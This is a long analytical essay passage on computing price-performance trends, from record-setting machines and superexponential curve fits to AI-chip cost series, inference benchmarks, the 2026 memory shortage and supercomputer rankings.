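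Coyle and Hampton conclude that the fall in costs slowed in the mid-2010s "but not earlier", too late to explain weak productivity growth. Their main estimates contradict this, because the average yearly fall nearly halved after 2005. A second version, which splits the series into four periods, supports their conclusion better. Costs fell 29% per year until 2006 and 25% per year from 2006 to 2013, stalled until 2017, and then fell 14% per year. Both versions show a marked slowdown in the 2010s, but they differ on how much of it had already happened in the 2000s and whether it lasted.

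Graphics processors improved faster. Using Epoch AI's data on 470 of them, Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of 32-bit arithmetic fell 28% per year from 2006 to 2015 and 17% per year from 2015 to 2022. The effect on the overall trend depends on the share of computing that moved to graphics processors, and they had no data on that share. If it rose from 1% in 2006 to 5%, the combined cost fell 4% per year after 2015. If it rose to about 50%, the combined cost fell 17% per year, slightly faster than for graphics processors alone, because moving to a cheaper kind of computing itself lowers the average cost. With weights based on the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, the fall was 13% per year.

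Many users now rent computing from cloud providers instead of buying machines. Coyle and Hampton tracked the hourly price of two popular Amazon services in Britain and adjusted it for improvements in the hardware. The adjusted price fell fastest around the end of 2013, when a competitor entered the market, and has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s. A rental price can drop because a provider accepts a smaller profit, so the fall around 2013 is weak evidence of faster technical progress.

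## A statistical test of record-setting machines

Kurzweil described the acceleration of computing as a smooth double exponential, whereas Nordhaus found a sudden break around the Second World War. These descriptions lead to very different forecasts. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) fitted both kinds of curve to the same data, along with a plain exponential and a hyperbola. They could reject the plain exponential but not tell which of the other three was right.

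### Six series of records

The data came from *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2006) by Koh and Magee, who measured what a device does for its user, regardless of what it is made of, so a punch card and an optical disk can belong to the same series.

| Function | Measure | Measure per dollar | Technologies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storage | Megabits per cubic centimetre | Megabits per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic and optical disks |
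| Transmission | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second per kilometre per dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Calculation | MIPS | MIPS per dollar | Mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits |

Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century, and prices are in 2004 dollars. All six are record series.

The six measures are not independent of one another, because each measure per dollar shares its technologies with the measure beside it. The figures for calculation are also not independent of the lists by Kurzweil and Nordhaus. According to AI Impacts, those figures come largely from Moravec.

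Koh and Magee read all six trends as roughly exponential. Magee (2008) gave a reason to expect this in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*. Engineers build on what they can already do, so the yearly improvement should be proportional to existing capability, which produces exponential growth. He counted more than 40 long-run cases of such growth, at rates from about 1% to 45% per year. He also distrusted curves that level off. An S-curve fitted to Moore's original data would have put the limit below 10,000 components per chip, but by 2008 chips had about a billion.

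### How the test works

Koh and Magee had estimated growth rates by ordinary regression on logarithms:

log y(t) = α + βt + ε(t)

Here y is performance, α sets the starting level, β is the growth rate and ε is each point's distance from the line. The method assumes that the trend is straight and that the errors are independent, have the same spread throughout and follow a normal distribution. Nagy and colleagues found that in these data the trend is not straight and the errors are not independent.

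Records above the line tend to come in runs, as do those below it, so the errors are not independent. Ordinary regression treats every point in a run as independent evidence and therefore understates the uncertainty. Nagy and colleagues instead model the correlation between two errors as e^(−|t − t′|/ρ), which falls as the time between them, |t − t′|, grows. If ρ is ten years, errors one year apart have a correlation of 0.90 and errors 30 years apart have one of 0.05. Allowing for this correlation makes the exponential harder to reject, since a long run of correlated errors can look like a bend.

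To allow for a curved trend, they replaced the exponential with a more flexible formula:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

The shape parameter λ (lambda) determines how the curve bends. At λ = 1, the formula gives y = 1 + α + βt, which is growth by a constant amount per year. As λ approaches zero, the formula approaches e^(α + βt), which is exponential growth. When λ is negative, growth is faster than exponential.

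Differentiating the formula shows how this model differs from Magee's:

dy/dt = β · y^(1 − λ)

At λ = 0, the yearly improvement is proportional to y, as Magee assumed. At λ = −0.1, it is proportional to y^1.1, so the percentage growth rate doubles whenever performance rises a thousandfold. The doubling time then falls by a constant 0.693 × 0.1 = 0.069 years, or about 25 days, each year. A technology that currently doubles every two years would reach a doubling time of zero in 29 years, when the formula gives infinite performance.

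Nagy and colleagues estimated λ separately for each of the six series. All six estimates were negative and statistically significant, and the estimated doubling times shrank from 1900 to 1950 and again from 1950 to 2000. AI Impacts read growth rates off a version of the MIPS-per-dollar series that ran to 2014. The doubling times below are calculated from those rates and give some idea of the size of the change.

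| Period | Growth in MIPS per dollar | Average doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 48 years before 1940 | 250-fold | 6 years |
| 1940–2000 | 50 billion-fold | 20 months |
| 2000–2014 | 3,200-fold | 14 months |

Most of the change in doubling time comes between the first two rows. A wartime break in the trend would produce the same pattern, and the test does not rule one out. The test also assumes that departures from the trend fade away, but the switch from relays to vacuum tubes raised performance permanently. A model with permanent jumps might fit the same records with less curvature, or none.

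### Four curves that fit the past

Nagy and colleagues therefore compared their formula with the alternatives. In the two-piece exponential, growth has one constant rate up to some date and another afterwards. They let the fitting procedure choose the date because Jurvetson had warned them that a person who picks the segments can tell any story. In Kurzweil's double exponential, the logarithm of performance is a constant plus an exponential.

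A curve with more adjustable parameters will usually fit better even if it is no closer to the truth. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this:

BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of data points and L the likelihood, the probability of the data under the fitted curve. A lower score is better. With 30 data points, each extra parameter adds 3.4 to the score, so it has to multiply the likelihood by more than five to be worthwhile. The plain exponential has four parameters (two of them describe the errors), the hyperbola and the double exponential have five, and the two-piece exponential has six.

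The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola on all six measures except kilobits per second. The double exponential did worse than the hyperbola on four of the six. But the differences were too small to rank the models, so Nagy and colleagues declined to choose a best one.

They also rejected the plain exponential in favour of the two-piece version with a likelihood ratio test, which checks whether the better fit justifies the two extra parameters. If they used the standard formula for significance, this result is weaker evidence for a break than it appears. When growth has no break, there is no true break date to estimate, and searching for the best-fitting date will too often produce a break that seems significant. The finding that λ is below zero does not have this problem.

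The candidate curves describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. Suppose that performance now doubles every two years and that the doubling time is currently shrinking by 0.05 years per year. The table compares three continuations, as an illustration rather than a fit to the data. The first keeps the doubling time at two years, as the second piece of a two-piece exponential would.

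| Years ahead | Constant rate | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 32× | 51× | 54× |
| 20 | 1,000× | 8,000× | 15,000× |
| 30 | 33,000× | 5 million× | 220 million× |
| 40 | 1 million× | 22 billion× | infinite |

The two accelerating curves differ by 5% after ten years, far less than the usual scatter among machines, but by a factor of about 40 after 30 years.

Nagy and colleagues warned that their curves summarize past data and were chosen by how well they fit that same data, which makes them unreliable for prediction even with a penalty for extra parameters. They expected the two-piece exponential to predict poorly despite its good scores, because a growth rate that can change once can change again. The computer scientist Jim Gray had already described three periods of growth in *What Next?* in 1999. He estimated that price-performance doubled every seven years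 before transistors, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985 and every year after that.

### What infinite performance could mean

A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, but no machine can be infinitely fast, so the trend must fail before then. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, argue that this is no reason to dismiss the hyperbola. They treat the date as a limit on how long the trend can last before a different pattern must replace it. Kurzweil had derived similar equations in an appendix to his 2005 book but rejected them because infinite knowledge seemed impossible.

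Their main example is a 1960 article in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and population growth had been slowing for decades before it, mostly because birth rates fell. The example supports the claim that hyperbolic growth has to end, but also shows that the fitted date is a poor guide to when it will end.

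For the six technology series, the margins of error were too wide to give a meaningful date for a singularity. Such dates also change as data accumulate. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) shows this with fits to long-run historical data. A fit to the data up to the year 800, in Charlemagne's time, would have forecast a singularity 300 years ahead, while a fit to the data up to Napoleon's time would have forecast one only 30 years ahead.

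Nagy and colleagues also offered a possible explanation for the formula. Suppose that an innovation has many requirements and is complete only when the last of them is met. Let F(t) be the probability that this has happened by time t, and assume that

performance = −1 / ln F(t)

Performance is then 1.4 when completion is 50% likely, about 100 at 99% and about 1,000 at 99.9%. In statistical theory, the timing of the last of many independent events can take only three standard shapes. The first, with λ below zero, has a latest possible date, at which F reaches 1 and performance becomes infinite. The second has no latest date and gives exponential growth. The third has a long tail of late completions and gives slower growth. The derivation connects the three values of λ neatly, but it does not explain why innovations should have a latest possible date, as the superexponential case requires.

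### What keeping only records does

Nagy and colleagues preferred record-setting machines because the data were incomplete, and one can identify the best performance at each date without finding every ordinary machine. But this choice affects the result in several ways.

A record series does not show a stall until a new record ends it. If the best machine of 2005 had remained unbeaten for ten years, the series would have stopped in 2005, and a curve fitted to it in 2015 would have had the same growth rate as one fitted in 2005. Overstated speeds also do more harm than in an ordinary list, because an exaggerated figure enters the series as a record and then excludes accurate figures for later machines. Nagy and colleagues removed one entry, an AlphaServer from 2001, after Magee confirmed that it was wrong.

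Records also rise when manufacturers build more kinds of machine, even if the typical machine gets no faster. Suppose that speeds in a given year scatter around the typical value by a factor of three (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The fastest of 1,000 machines will then be about 6.5 times as fast as the fastest of ten. That difference is less than three doublings, which matters little over a century but is enough to distort the growth rate for a single decade.

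A machine can set a MIPS record at any price, so bigger budgets can raise the record. But MIPS per dollar also shows acceleration, so bigger budgets cannot fully explain the acceleration.

*On the records* (2017) compared record-breaking in technology, biology, sports and games and found that records tended to accelerate only in technology. Its study of marathon running also found that records alone can hide much of what is happening among the runners. The acceleration that Nagy and colleagues found may therefore hold for the best machines but not for those most people use.

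### Slowdowns since the mid-2000s

In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) examined Kurzweil's claim that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially. They extended Koh and Magee's figures for MIPS per dollar with newer processors and added other measures.

| Measure | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| MIPS per dollar | Still roughly exponential to 2014 |
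| Clock speed | Exponential growth ended in 2004 |
| Capacity of new DRAM memory chips | Doubled every 18 months for about 20 years, every two years from 1998, and once between 2006 and 2010 |
| SRAM (a faster type of memory) per dollar | Rose steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards |
| Hard-drive capacity per dollar | Exponential for about 30 years, then nearly flat after 2011 |

The hard-drive trend broke after floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011, an event that no curve fitted to earlier data could have taken into account. Hard-drive prices rose and then stayed fairly flat, and companies that had planned their services around ever cheaper storage struggled to maintain their own prices. Kurzweil's 2005 book used a 2002 industry roadmap to extend the clock-speed trend to 2016, but actual speeds fell far short.

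Muehlhauser and Rieber also think that Kurzweil and Tuomi disagreed partly because they meant different things by "exponential". Tuomi meant growth at a constant percentage rate, while Kurzweil used the word loosely and replied as if Tuomi had claimed that progress was linear. Kurzweil's evidence was that he had used a quarter-MIPS computer costing millions of dollars in 1967 and later bought a 1,000-MIPS one for $2,000, which shows enormous growth but doesn't show that the rate was constant.

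Even their one intact trend needs a qualification. AI Impacts noticed that the MIPS-per-dollar values seem to drop sharply in the last few years, which could not happen in a strict record series. The data also appear to include only ordinary processors, not graphics chips.

These slowdowns do not overturn the result of Nagy and colleagues. Most came after the period their data cover, and growth was faster in the late twentieth century than in the nineteenth. But the slowdowns count heavily against extending the hyperbola or the double exponential, because both require doubling times to keep shrinking, and the doubling time for DRAM chips rose from 18 months to four years.

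### Later tests

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, defended the view that performance grows exponentially with data on 28 technologies. In all of them, a straight line fitted the logarithm of performance well. But a straight line can fit well even when the logarithm follows a curve. If the yearly growth rate climbs steadily from zero, a straight line still explains 94% of the variation in the logarithm.

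Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) applied a harder test, forecasting later data from earlier data, to the costs of 62 technologies. The most accurate of six rules was Wright's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage whenever the total number of units ever made doubles. A constant exponential was nearly as accurate. The six rules did not include the hyperbola or the double exponential, so this was not a direct re-test. Wright's law suggests one reason for acceleration. If cost falls 20% per doubling of total production, and production goes from doubling every two years to doubling every year, the same 20% fall takes half as long. Progress would slow again once production growth slowed.

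The nearest thing to a re-test on newer data concerns ordinary processors. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (2024) let the shape of the trend vary for SPEC's integer scores for single-task speed. The best fit was

log y = 2.69 · t^0.25 − 9.14

An exponent of 1 would mean exponential growth, and a higher one superexponential growth. With an exponent of 0.25, the doubling time grows by a factor of about 1.7 whenever the time since the start of the series doubles. This trend describes average scores rather than records, and it measures single-task speed, which was affected more than any other measure when clock speeds stopped rising.

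Price records that include graphics cards are a fairer comparison, and they also show a slowdown. A commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* used Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware to time three successive hundredfold gains in FLOP/s per dollar. The gains took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003 and 11 years from 2012, so the average doubling time rose from 11 months to 16 and then 20. The list is a weak source, and AI Impacts could not confirm its entry for 2015. But doubling times shrink under a superexponential trend, and the list's errors would have to be large to make them appear to lengthen this much.

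## The price-performance of AI chips

For at least a decade, the cheapest arithmetic has come from graphics processors and the AI chips that developed from them. Estimates of how long their price-performance takes to double range from under two years to almost five. The estimates differ mainly in which chips and which kind of arithmetic they count. None includes the price rises of 2026.

### From four years to sixteen

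AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) reported that the most computing power a dollar could buy was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Over the previous quarter-century, it had grown tenfold about every four years. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, so the doubling time had lengthened from about 14 months to between three and five years.

The estimate came from a chart of NVIDIA and AMD graphics cards and a few Intel processors, with theoretical 32-bit speeds and launch prices mostly from Wikipedia. AI Impacts estimated the slope by eye at between a threefold gain in eight years and a tenfold gain in ten years. It also used archived pages from PassMark, a company that publishes benchmark scores and prices. The best values on those pages appeared and vanished, which suggested errors, so AI Impacts tracked the 95th percentile of the 50 best-value cards. On that measure,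 performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years.

AI Impacts acknowledged that many cards had no recorded launch price and that benchmarks with the same name sometimes gave different results after an update. The researchers found mistakes by investigating implausible results, so they probably missed some that produced plausible ones. Neither dataset showed a slowdown within its own period, so the contrast with the faster trend depends on comparing the two datasets, and AI Impacts noted that they used slightly different measures.

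Later graphics cards fit the slower trend. AMD's RX 580, a $199 card from 2017, performed about 31 billion 32-bit operations per second per dollar. The RX 7600 of 2023 performed 79 billion, so performance per dollar doubled every four and a half years, without adjusting for inflation.

In 2022, Epoch AI estimated a faster rate than AI Impacts by fitting a line to 470 graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance doubled about every two and a half years for the whole set, every two years for the models AI researchers used, and every three years for the leading models of each period. The three-year figure is at the edge of AI Impacts' range. The choice of chips explains much of the disagreement, since AI Impacts looked only for the cheapest computing power.

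The choice of years also matters, since Coyle and Hampton found slower progress in the same processors after 2015. But that slowdown does not explain AI Impacts' slower rate, because most of AI Impacts' data came from before 2015.

Number format explains little of this gap, because both groups counted 32-bit operations, but it can change a trend completely. AI Impacts also collected 64-bit speeds for its cards and found no progress in price-performance over five years, because manufacturers had stopped designing for 64-bit work. Shorter formats had the opposite effect. Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study, republished by the electronics site ALLPCB, covered 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023 and recorded new formats from 2016 onward. It estimated that 16-bit arithmetic on circuits built for matrix multiplication was roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If price-performance in a fixed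 format doubles every 2.1 years, it doubles 3.3 times in seven years. A list that switches to the faster arithmetic during those years gains another 3.3 doublings from the tenfold speedup, which shortens its doubling time to about one year.

### Epoch AI's series weighted by spending

In 2026 Epoch AI stopped treating each chip model as one point and calculated what the average dollar bought. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total performance of all the AI chips sold by the total spent on them:

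performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units sold)

The calculation covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, weighted by sales volume. Performance is in bit-operations per second (peak speed times bits per number), and prices are in 2025 dollars.

The average dollar spent on AI chips bought 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% per year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, or a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Over 20 years, the two ends of that interval would differ by a factor of about 50. The interval is probably too narrow, because neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips and are not independent evidence. Measured from the first quarter to the last, growth was about 40% per year. The fitted line is steeper because the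 data bend sharply in the middle.

Epoch AI's figures for individual chips show why. Combining them gives these averages, scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Share of spending on GB200 and GB300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Early 2024 | 0.94 | 0% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 1.03 | 0% |
| Early 2025 | 1.60 | 47% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
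| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.33 | 79% |

The GB200 and GB300 belong to Blackwell, the generation of NVIDIA chips that followed the H100. Each chip's value changed little while it was on sale. The GB200 went from 1.72 to 1.76, and the H100 went from 0.80 to 1.00 over three years. Nearly all the growth came from buyers moving to newer chips, and growth had almost stopped by the last quarter, when most buyers had moved.

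A series that tracked only the record values among the same chips would have been flat for more than a year while the average more than doubled. Google's TPU v6e, which first appears in the third quarter of 2024, had the best value at 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, and no later chip beat it before the end of 2025. It received under 3% of spending in the final quarter, and its lead is partly due to accounting, since the series uses Google's own cost as its price.

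According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, once outside companies such as Anthropic buy Google's chips, the cost of those chips will change to reflect the price that all customers pay. This accounting change, which is unrelated to technology, could make the series fall.

### How much came from shorter number formats

Epoch AI also compares NVIDIA's GB300 with the P100, which launched about nine years earlier, in 2016. After adjusting for inflation, the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch but performs roughly 200 times as many bit-operations per second, which works out to about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is 5.2 doublings in nine years, or one every 21 months. This matches the growth of 49% per year since 2023, but the agreement is partly luck, because one pair of chips can't establish a trend.

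Measuring performance in bit-operations removes the advantage of shorter formats only if a chip's speed doubles when the numbers are half as long. The GB300, which NVIDIA designed for 4-bit work, triples its speed instead, from 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second to 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Part of the gain therefore still depends on the 4-bit format.

NVIDIA's specifications allow the same comparison in other units. The fastest format on the P100 was 16-bit, at 18.7 trillion operations per second.

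| What is counted | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations in each chip's fastest format | 800× | 145× | 15 months |
| Bit-operations | 200× | 37× | 21 months |
| 16-bit operations | 134× | 24× | 23 months |
| Ordinary 32-bit operations | 9× | 1.6× | 14 years |
| 64-bit operations | 0.3× | 0.05× | none (a decline) |

Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic made the GB300 six times as fast, which accounts for 2.6 of the 7.2 doublings in the first row. Most of the rest came from circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, which the P100 did not have, and from more and better transistors.

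The gain from shorter formats cannot continue for long. The length of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit, and models give worse answers when their numbers are too coarse. A forecast that extends the first row's 15-month doubling time would therefore need another source of improvement.

### Why peak speed misleads

A chip reaches its peak speed only if memory can supply numbers as fast as the arithmetic circuits use them, and memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. According to ALLPCB's account of a 2023 Epoch AI study, the arithmetic speed of graphics processors doubled every 2.3 years, memory capacity every four years and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read from memory) every 4.1 years. Over ten years, those rates give a 20-fold gain in arithmetic speed but less than a sixfold gain in both capacity and bandwidth.

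The imbalance matters most for running finished models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and use each weight in about two operations. If it serves several requests at once, it can read the weights once and use them for all the requests. A simplified formula for the time needed to produce one token for every request is

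time = the larger of 2NB / F and Nb / M

where N is the number of weights in use, B the number of simultaneous requests, F the operations per second, b the bytes per weight and M the bandwidth in bytes per second. The first term is the time for arithmetic and the second the time for reading.

NVIDIA's H20, the slower chip it designed for China, can keep up with the H100 when reading memory takes longer than arithmetic. Each second, the H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes from memory, while the H20 can perform 296 trillion operations and read 4 trillion bytes. When the chips process ten requests at once, reading takes longer than arithmetic on both, and the H20 is about 20% faster. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 requests and is nearly seven times as fast at 300. Epoch AI's price-performance series gives the H20 a third of the H100's performance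 per dollar, which is too low for many of the tasks buyers wanted it for.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, built a fuller model that also includes the speed of the links between chips and the delays in using them. It searches for the best way to divide a language model among chips and the best number of simultaneous requests. The result for each language model is a curve showing how much more each token costs when tokens are generated faster.

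An AI system's total output can depend heavily on how many requests it serves at once. In November 2026 the industry group MLCommons published tests of NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the system produced 48,929 tokens per second when serving 1,536 requests and 804 when serving five, a 61-fold difference with no change in peak speed. Each user got about 32 tokens per second in the first case and 161 in the second. The 90th-percentile delay before the first token was a fifth of a second with five requests and more than nine seconds with 1,536.

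### The Inference Performance Index

In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026), of Epoch AI, presented an index that compares chips by how much work they can do when running models. The index accounts for arithmetic, memory and the links between chips. It uses one fixed workload, described in a Russian trade-press article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), in which an AI agent has already read 262,000 tokens of text and each new request adds about 1,000 more. The system keeps its intermediate results for the earlier text in memory so that it doesn't have to read the text again. Each request needs its own stored results, so requests served together cannot share them as they share the model's weights.

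By this index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, as Nexithon Technologies reports, although it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. It has eight times the capacity of an H200. The index therefore puts the H200 at about three times the capacity of the H100, even though the two chips perform arithmetic at the same speed.

A threefold difference is plausible because a model's weights take up a fixed amount of memory, and only the rest is available for stored text. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory and eight H200s have 1,128. If the weights take up 500 gigabytes, the H100s have 140 left and the H200s have 628, or 4.5 times as much. The H200s can therefore fit many more long requests, though the extra memory would make little difference for a small model with short requests.

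The links between chips also matter. NVIDIA sells the same Blackwell Ultra silicon in groups of eight and in racks of 72 with fast connections throughout. In the index, each chip in the rack has 1.9 times the capacity of a chip in a group of eight.

Price-performance depends on the measure. Epoch AI's prices imply that a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100. Per dollar, it offers 1.5 times as many 8-bit operations, 2.3 times as many bit-operations and 15 times as much capacity for running agents. A trend line for 8-bit arithmetic would therefore greatly understate the improvement for buyers who use the GB300 to run agents.

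But the index is calculated from hardware and leaves out software quality. When Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted output. Comparisons between chips still hold if software falls short by a similar factor on all of them, but a newer chip with immature software could fall further short. Software and storage can also make a large difference on the same chip. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran a coding workload on eight B300s for eight hours. Storing the text of earlier requests on flash drives produced 3.7 times as many tokens as relying on the chips' own memory, because the chips no longer had to reprocess most of it. WEKA sells such storage, so it had an interest in the result.

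The best-value chip also changes with the task. Amazon tells its cloud customers, in guidance cited by Nexithon Technologies, that the H200 delivers 3.8 times the output of the small L4 chip for 3.5 times the cost. The L40S, a mid-range chip, delivers 2.5 times the L4's output for 1.7 times the cost, or about a third more output per dollar than the H200. Amazon recommends the L40S for many mid-sized models, which don't need the H200's memory.

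The large gains for agents may already be slowing. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that total capacity, measured by the index, grew 4.6× in the year to mid-2026 (90% interval: 4.2× to 5.1×). Blackwell chips supplied 73% of that capacity but only half of the world's peak 8-bit speed. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than the 4.6× growth in the total. Moving from the H200 to the GB300 brought an eightfold gain, while the next step, to the Vera Rubin VR200, brings about 2.2×.

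### Higher prices in 2026

When AI Impacts wrote in 2017, the price of computing was falling even on unchanged hardware. One large Amazon server cost $1.17 an hour on a long contract in April 2015 and $0.62 in October 2017. In 2026, existing graphics processors became more expensive both to buy and to rent.

The RTX PRO 6000, an NVIDIA workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory, cost about $8,565 in March 2025 and $16,000 in August 2026. The card was no faster, so its performance per dollar fell by 46% in 17 months, before adjusting for inflation. At the trend rate of 49% per year, it would have risen by 76%. A $16,000 card in August 2026 would have had to be 3.3 times as fast as the RTX PRO 6000 to be on that trend. The comparison is a little harsh, because the trend came from buyers moving to new chips and did not depend on old chips falling in price.

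Memory is a large part of the explanation. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have sold all they can make through 2027, and that the head of SK hynix expects 2027 to be the worst year of the shortage. Micron says high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary computer memory of the same capacity. A manufacturer that switches a wafer to high-bandwidth memory therefore loses far more ordinary memory than it gains in high-bandwidth memory, which helps explain why the shortage also affects cards like the RTX PRO 6000 that use other types.

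Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argues that demand for computing power is likely to exceed supply soon if current trends continue, especially for agents that work with long texts. It predicts that access to the most capable models will become more expensive and that everyday users will move to smaller ones.

The shortage may also change the chips. NVIDIA is reportedly testing versions of its future Rubin Ultra with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory, compared with 288 in the GB300. Removing memory doesn't necessarily lower a chip's peak speed, so peak speed per dollar could improve even as the chip became worse at serving long requests. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, has 216 gibibytes of memory but reads 15.4 trillion bytes per second, nearly twice as many as the GB300. In OpenAI's tests, it produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per kilowatt as NVIDIA's Blackwell racks. OpenAI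 did not test it against Vera Rubin, and the chip cannot train models.

The figure of 49% per year, which Epoch AI still listed in November 2026, does not yet reflect any of this. The data end in 2025 because later sales estimates are incomplete. Even with newer data, the method would miss a case like the RTX PRO 6000, because Epoch AI gives every chip except the H100 a single price for its whole life.

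Whether 2026 is a pause in the trend or a break from it depends on the price-performance of new chips. NVIDIA's Rubin performs 2.3 times as many 4-bit operations per second as the GB300 and arrives a little over a year later. By Epoch AI's measure, Rubin would keep to the 49% trend if it cost no more than about 1.4 times as much as the GB300, and would still improve price-performance at twice the price. The trend was also nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024 and recovered once Blackwell went on sale.

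The hard-drive market is a less encouraging precedent. Capacity per dollar stayed nearly flat after the 2011 floods in Thailand, even though the disruption was temporary. AI chips also have fewer easy gains left, because they already use short number formats and transistor density is rising slowly.

The price rises look temporary, because they come from a shortage that new memory factories can relieve, though probably not before 2028. A return to 49% growth afterwards is much less certain, because design improvements would have to replace the gains that came from shorter number formats, and memory would have to improve faster than it has so far.

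## The largest computers and AI training runs

The power of the largest computers depends on budgets as well as technology, so it can keep rising after price-performance stalls, as long as someone pays for bigger machines.

Prices of supercomputers are often secret, but their power consumption gives a rough idea of their size. IBM's Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, drew about 2.3 megawatts. The current leader, China's LineShine, draws 42.2 megawatts, according to TOP500 (2026), the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. LineShine is about 2,100 times as fast as Roadrunner (11 doublings) and draws 18 times as much power (four doublings). More than a third of the doublings in speed therefore came from building a machine that draws more power.

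### The TOP500 since 1993

A group of computer scientists has published the TOP500 list twice a year since 1993, ranking machines by the Linpack benchmark. In this test, a computer solves n linear equations with n unknowns using 64-bit numbers. This takes about (2/3) · n³ operations, and the score is the number of operations divided by the time. The operator chooses n, usually about as large as the memory allows. The task has stayed the same for more than 30 years, so scores can be compared across years without the chain of different tests that Nordhaus used.

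The Linpack benchmark suits supercomputers unusually well. LineShine scores 2.198 exaflop/s on it (1 exaflop/s = 10^18 FLOP/s), or 80% of its theoretical peak. On HPCG, a benchmark that depends much more on fetching data from memory, it reaches only 0.022 exaflop/s. LineShine ranks first on both tests, but fourth on a version of Linpack that allows shorter number formats.

The table gives yearly growth rates calculated from the Linpack scores in the June lists of 1993, 2008 and 2013 and the November list of 2026.

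| Linpack performance | 1993–2008 | 2008–2013 | 2013–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest machine | 92% | 101% | 36% |
| All 500 machines together | 85% | 80% | 40% |
| Machine in 500th place | 94% | 61% | 29% |

Growth in the speed of the 500th-ranked machine slowed first, soon after clock speeds stopped rising. The top of the list stayed on trend for another five years, partly because governments bought much bigger machines. Tianhe-2, the Chinese machine that led the list in 2013, drew nearly eight times as much power as Roadrunner. After 2013, growth at the top slowed too. If the combined speed of the 500 machines had kept growing at its average rate for 1993 to 2013, it would now be about 40 times higher.

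In June 2008, a forecaster who extended the trend for the fastest machine would have expected the first exaflop/s in early 2019. The American machine Frontier reached it in 2022. The forecast would have been off by only about three years because most of the slowdown came in the second half of the period from 2008 to 2022.

Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the newest list, from November 2026, has the same top ten as the previous one and only 27 new machines, the fewest in the list's history. Combined performance rose 4.4% in six months, or about 9% per year, to 19.57 exaflop/s. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes the lack of new machines to AI companies buying up memory and other components. The list is therefore a poor guide to how fast technology is improving now.

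### The AI systems that are missing

Owners choose whether to submit a score. The Next Platform (2025) names China's national laboratories and a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois among those that refuse. Most large AI companies don't submit scores either. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only machine in the top ten owned by one. It has 14,400 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and scores 0.56 exaflop/s.

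Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened in September 2024, started with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. At Eagle's score per chip, it would have reached about 3.9 exaflop/s, more than twice the score of the machine that ranked first on the TOP500 that November. Other sites missing from the list include Amazon's New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

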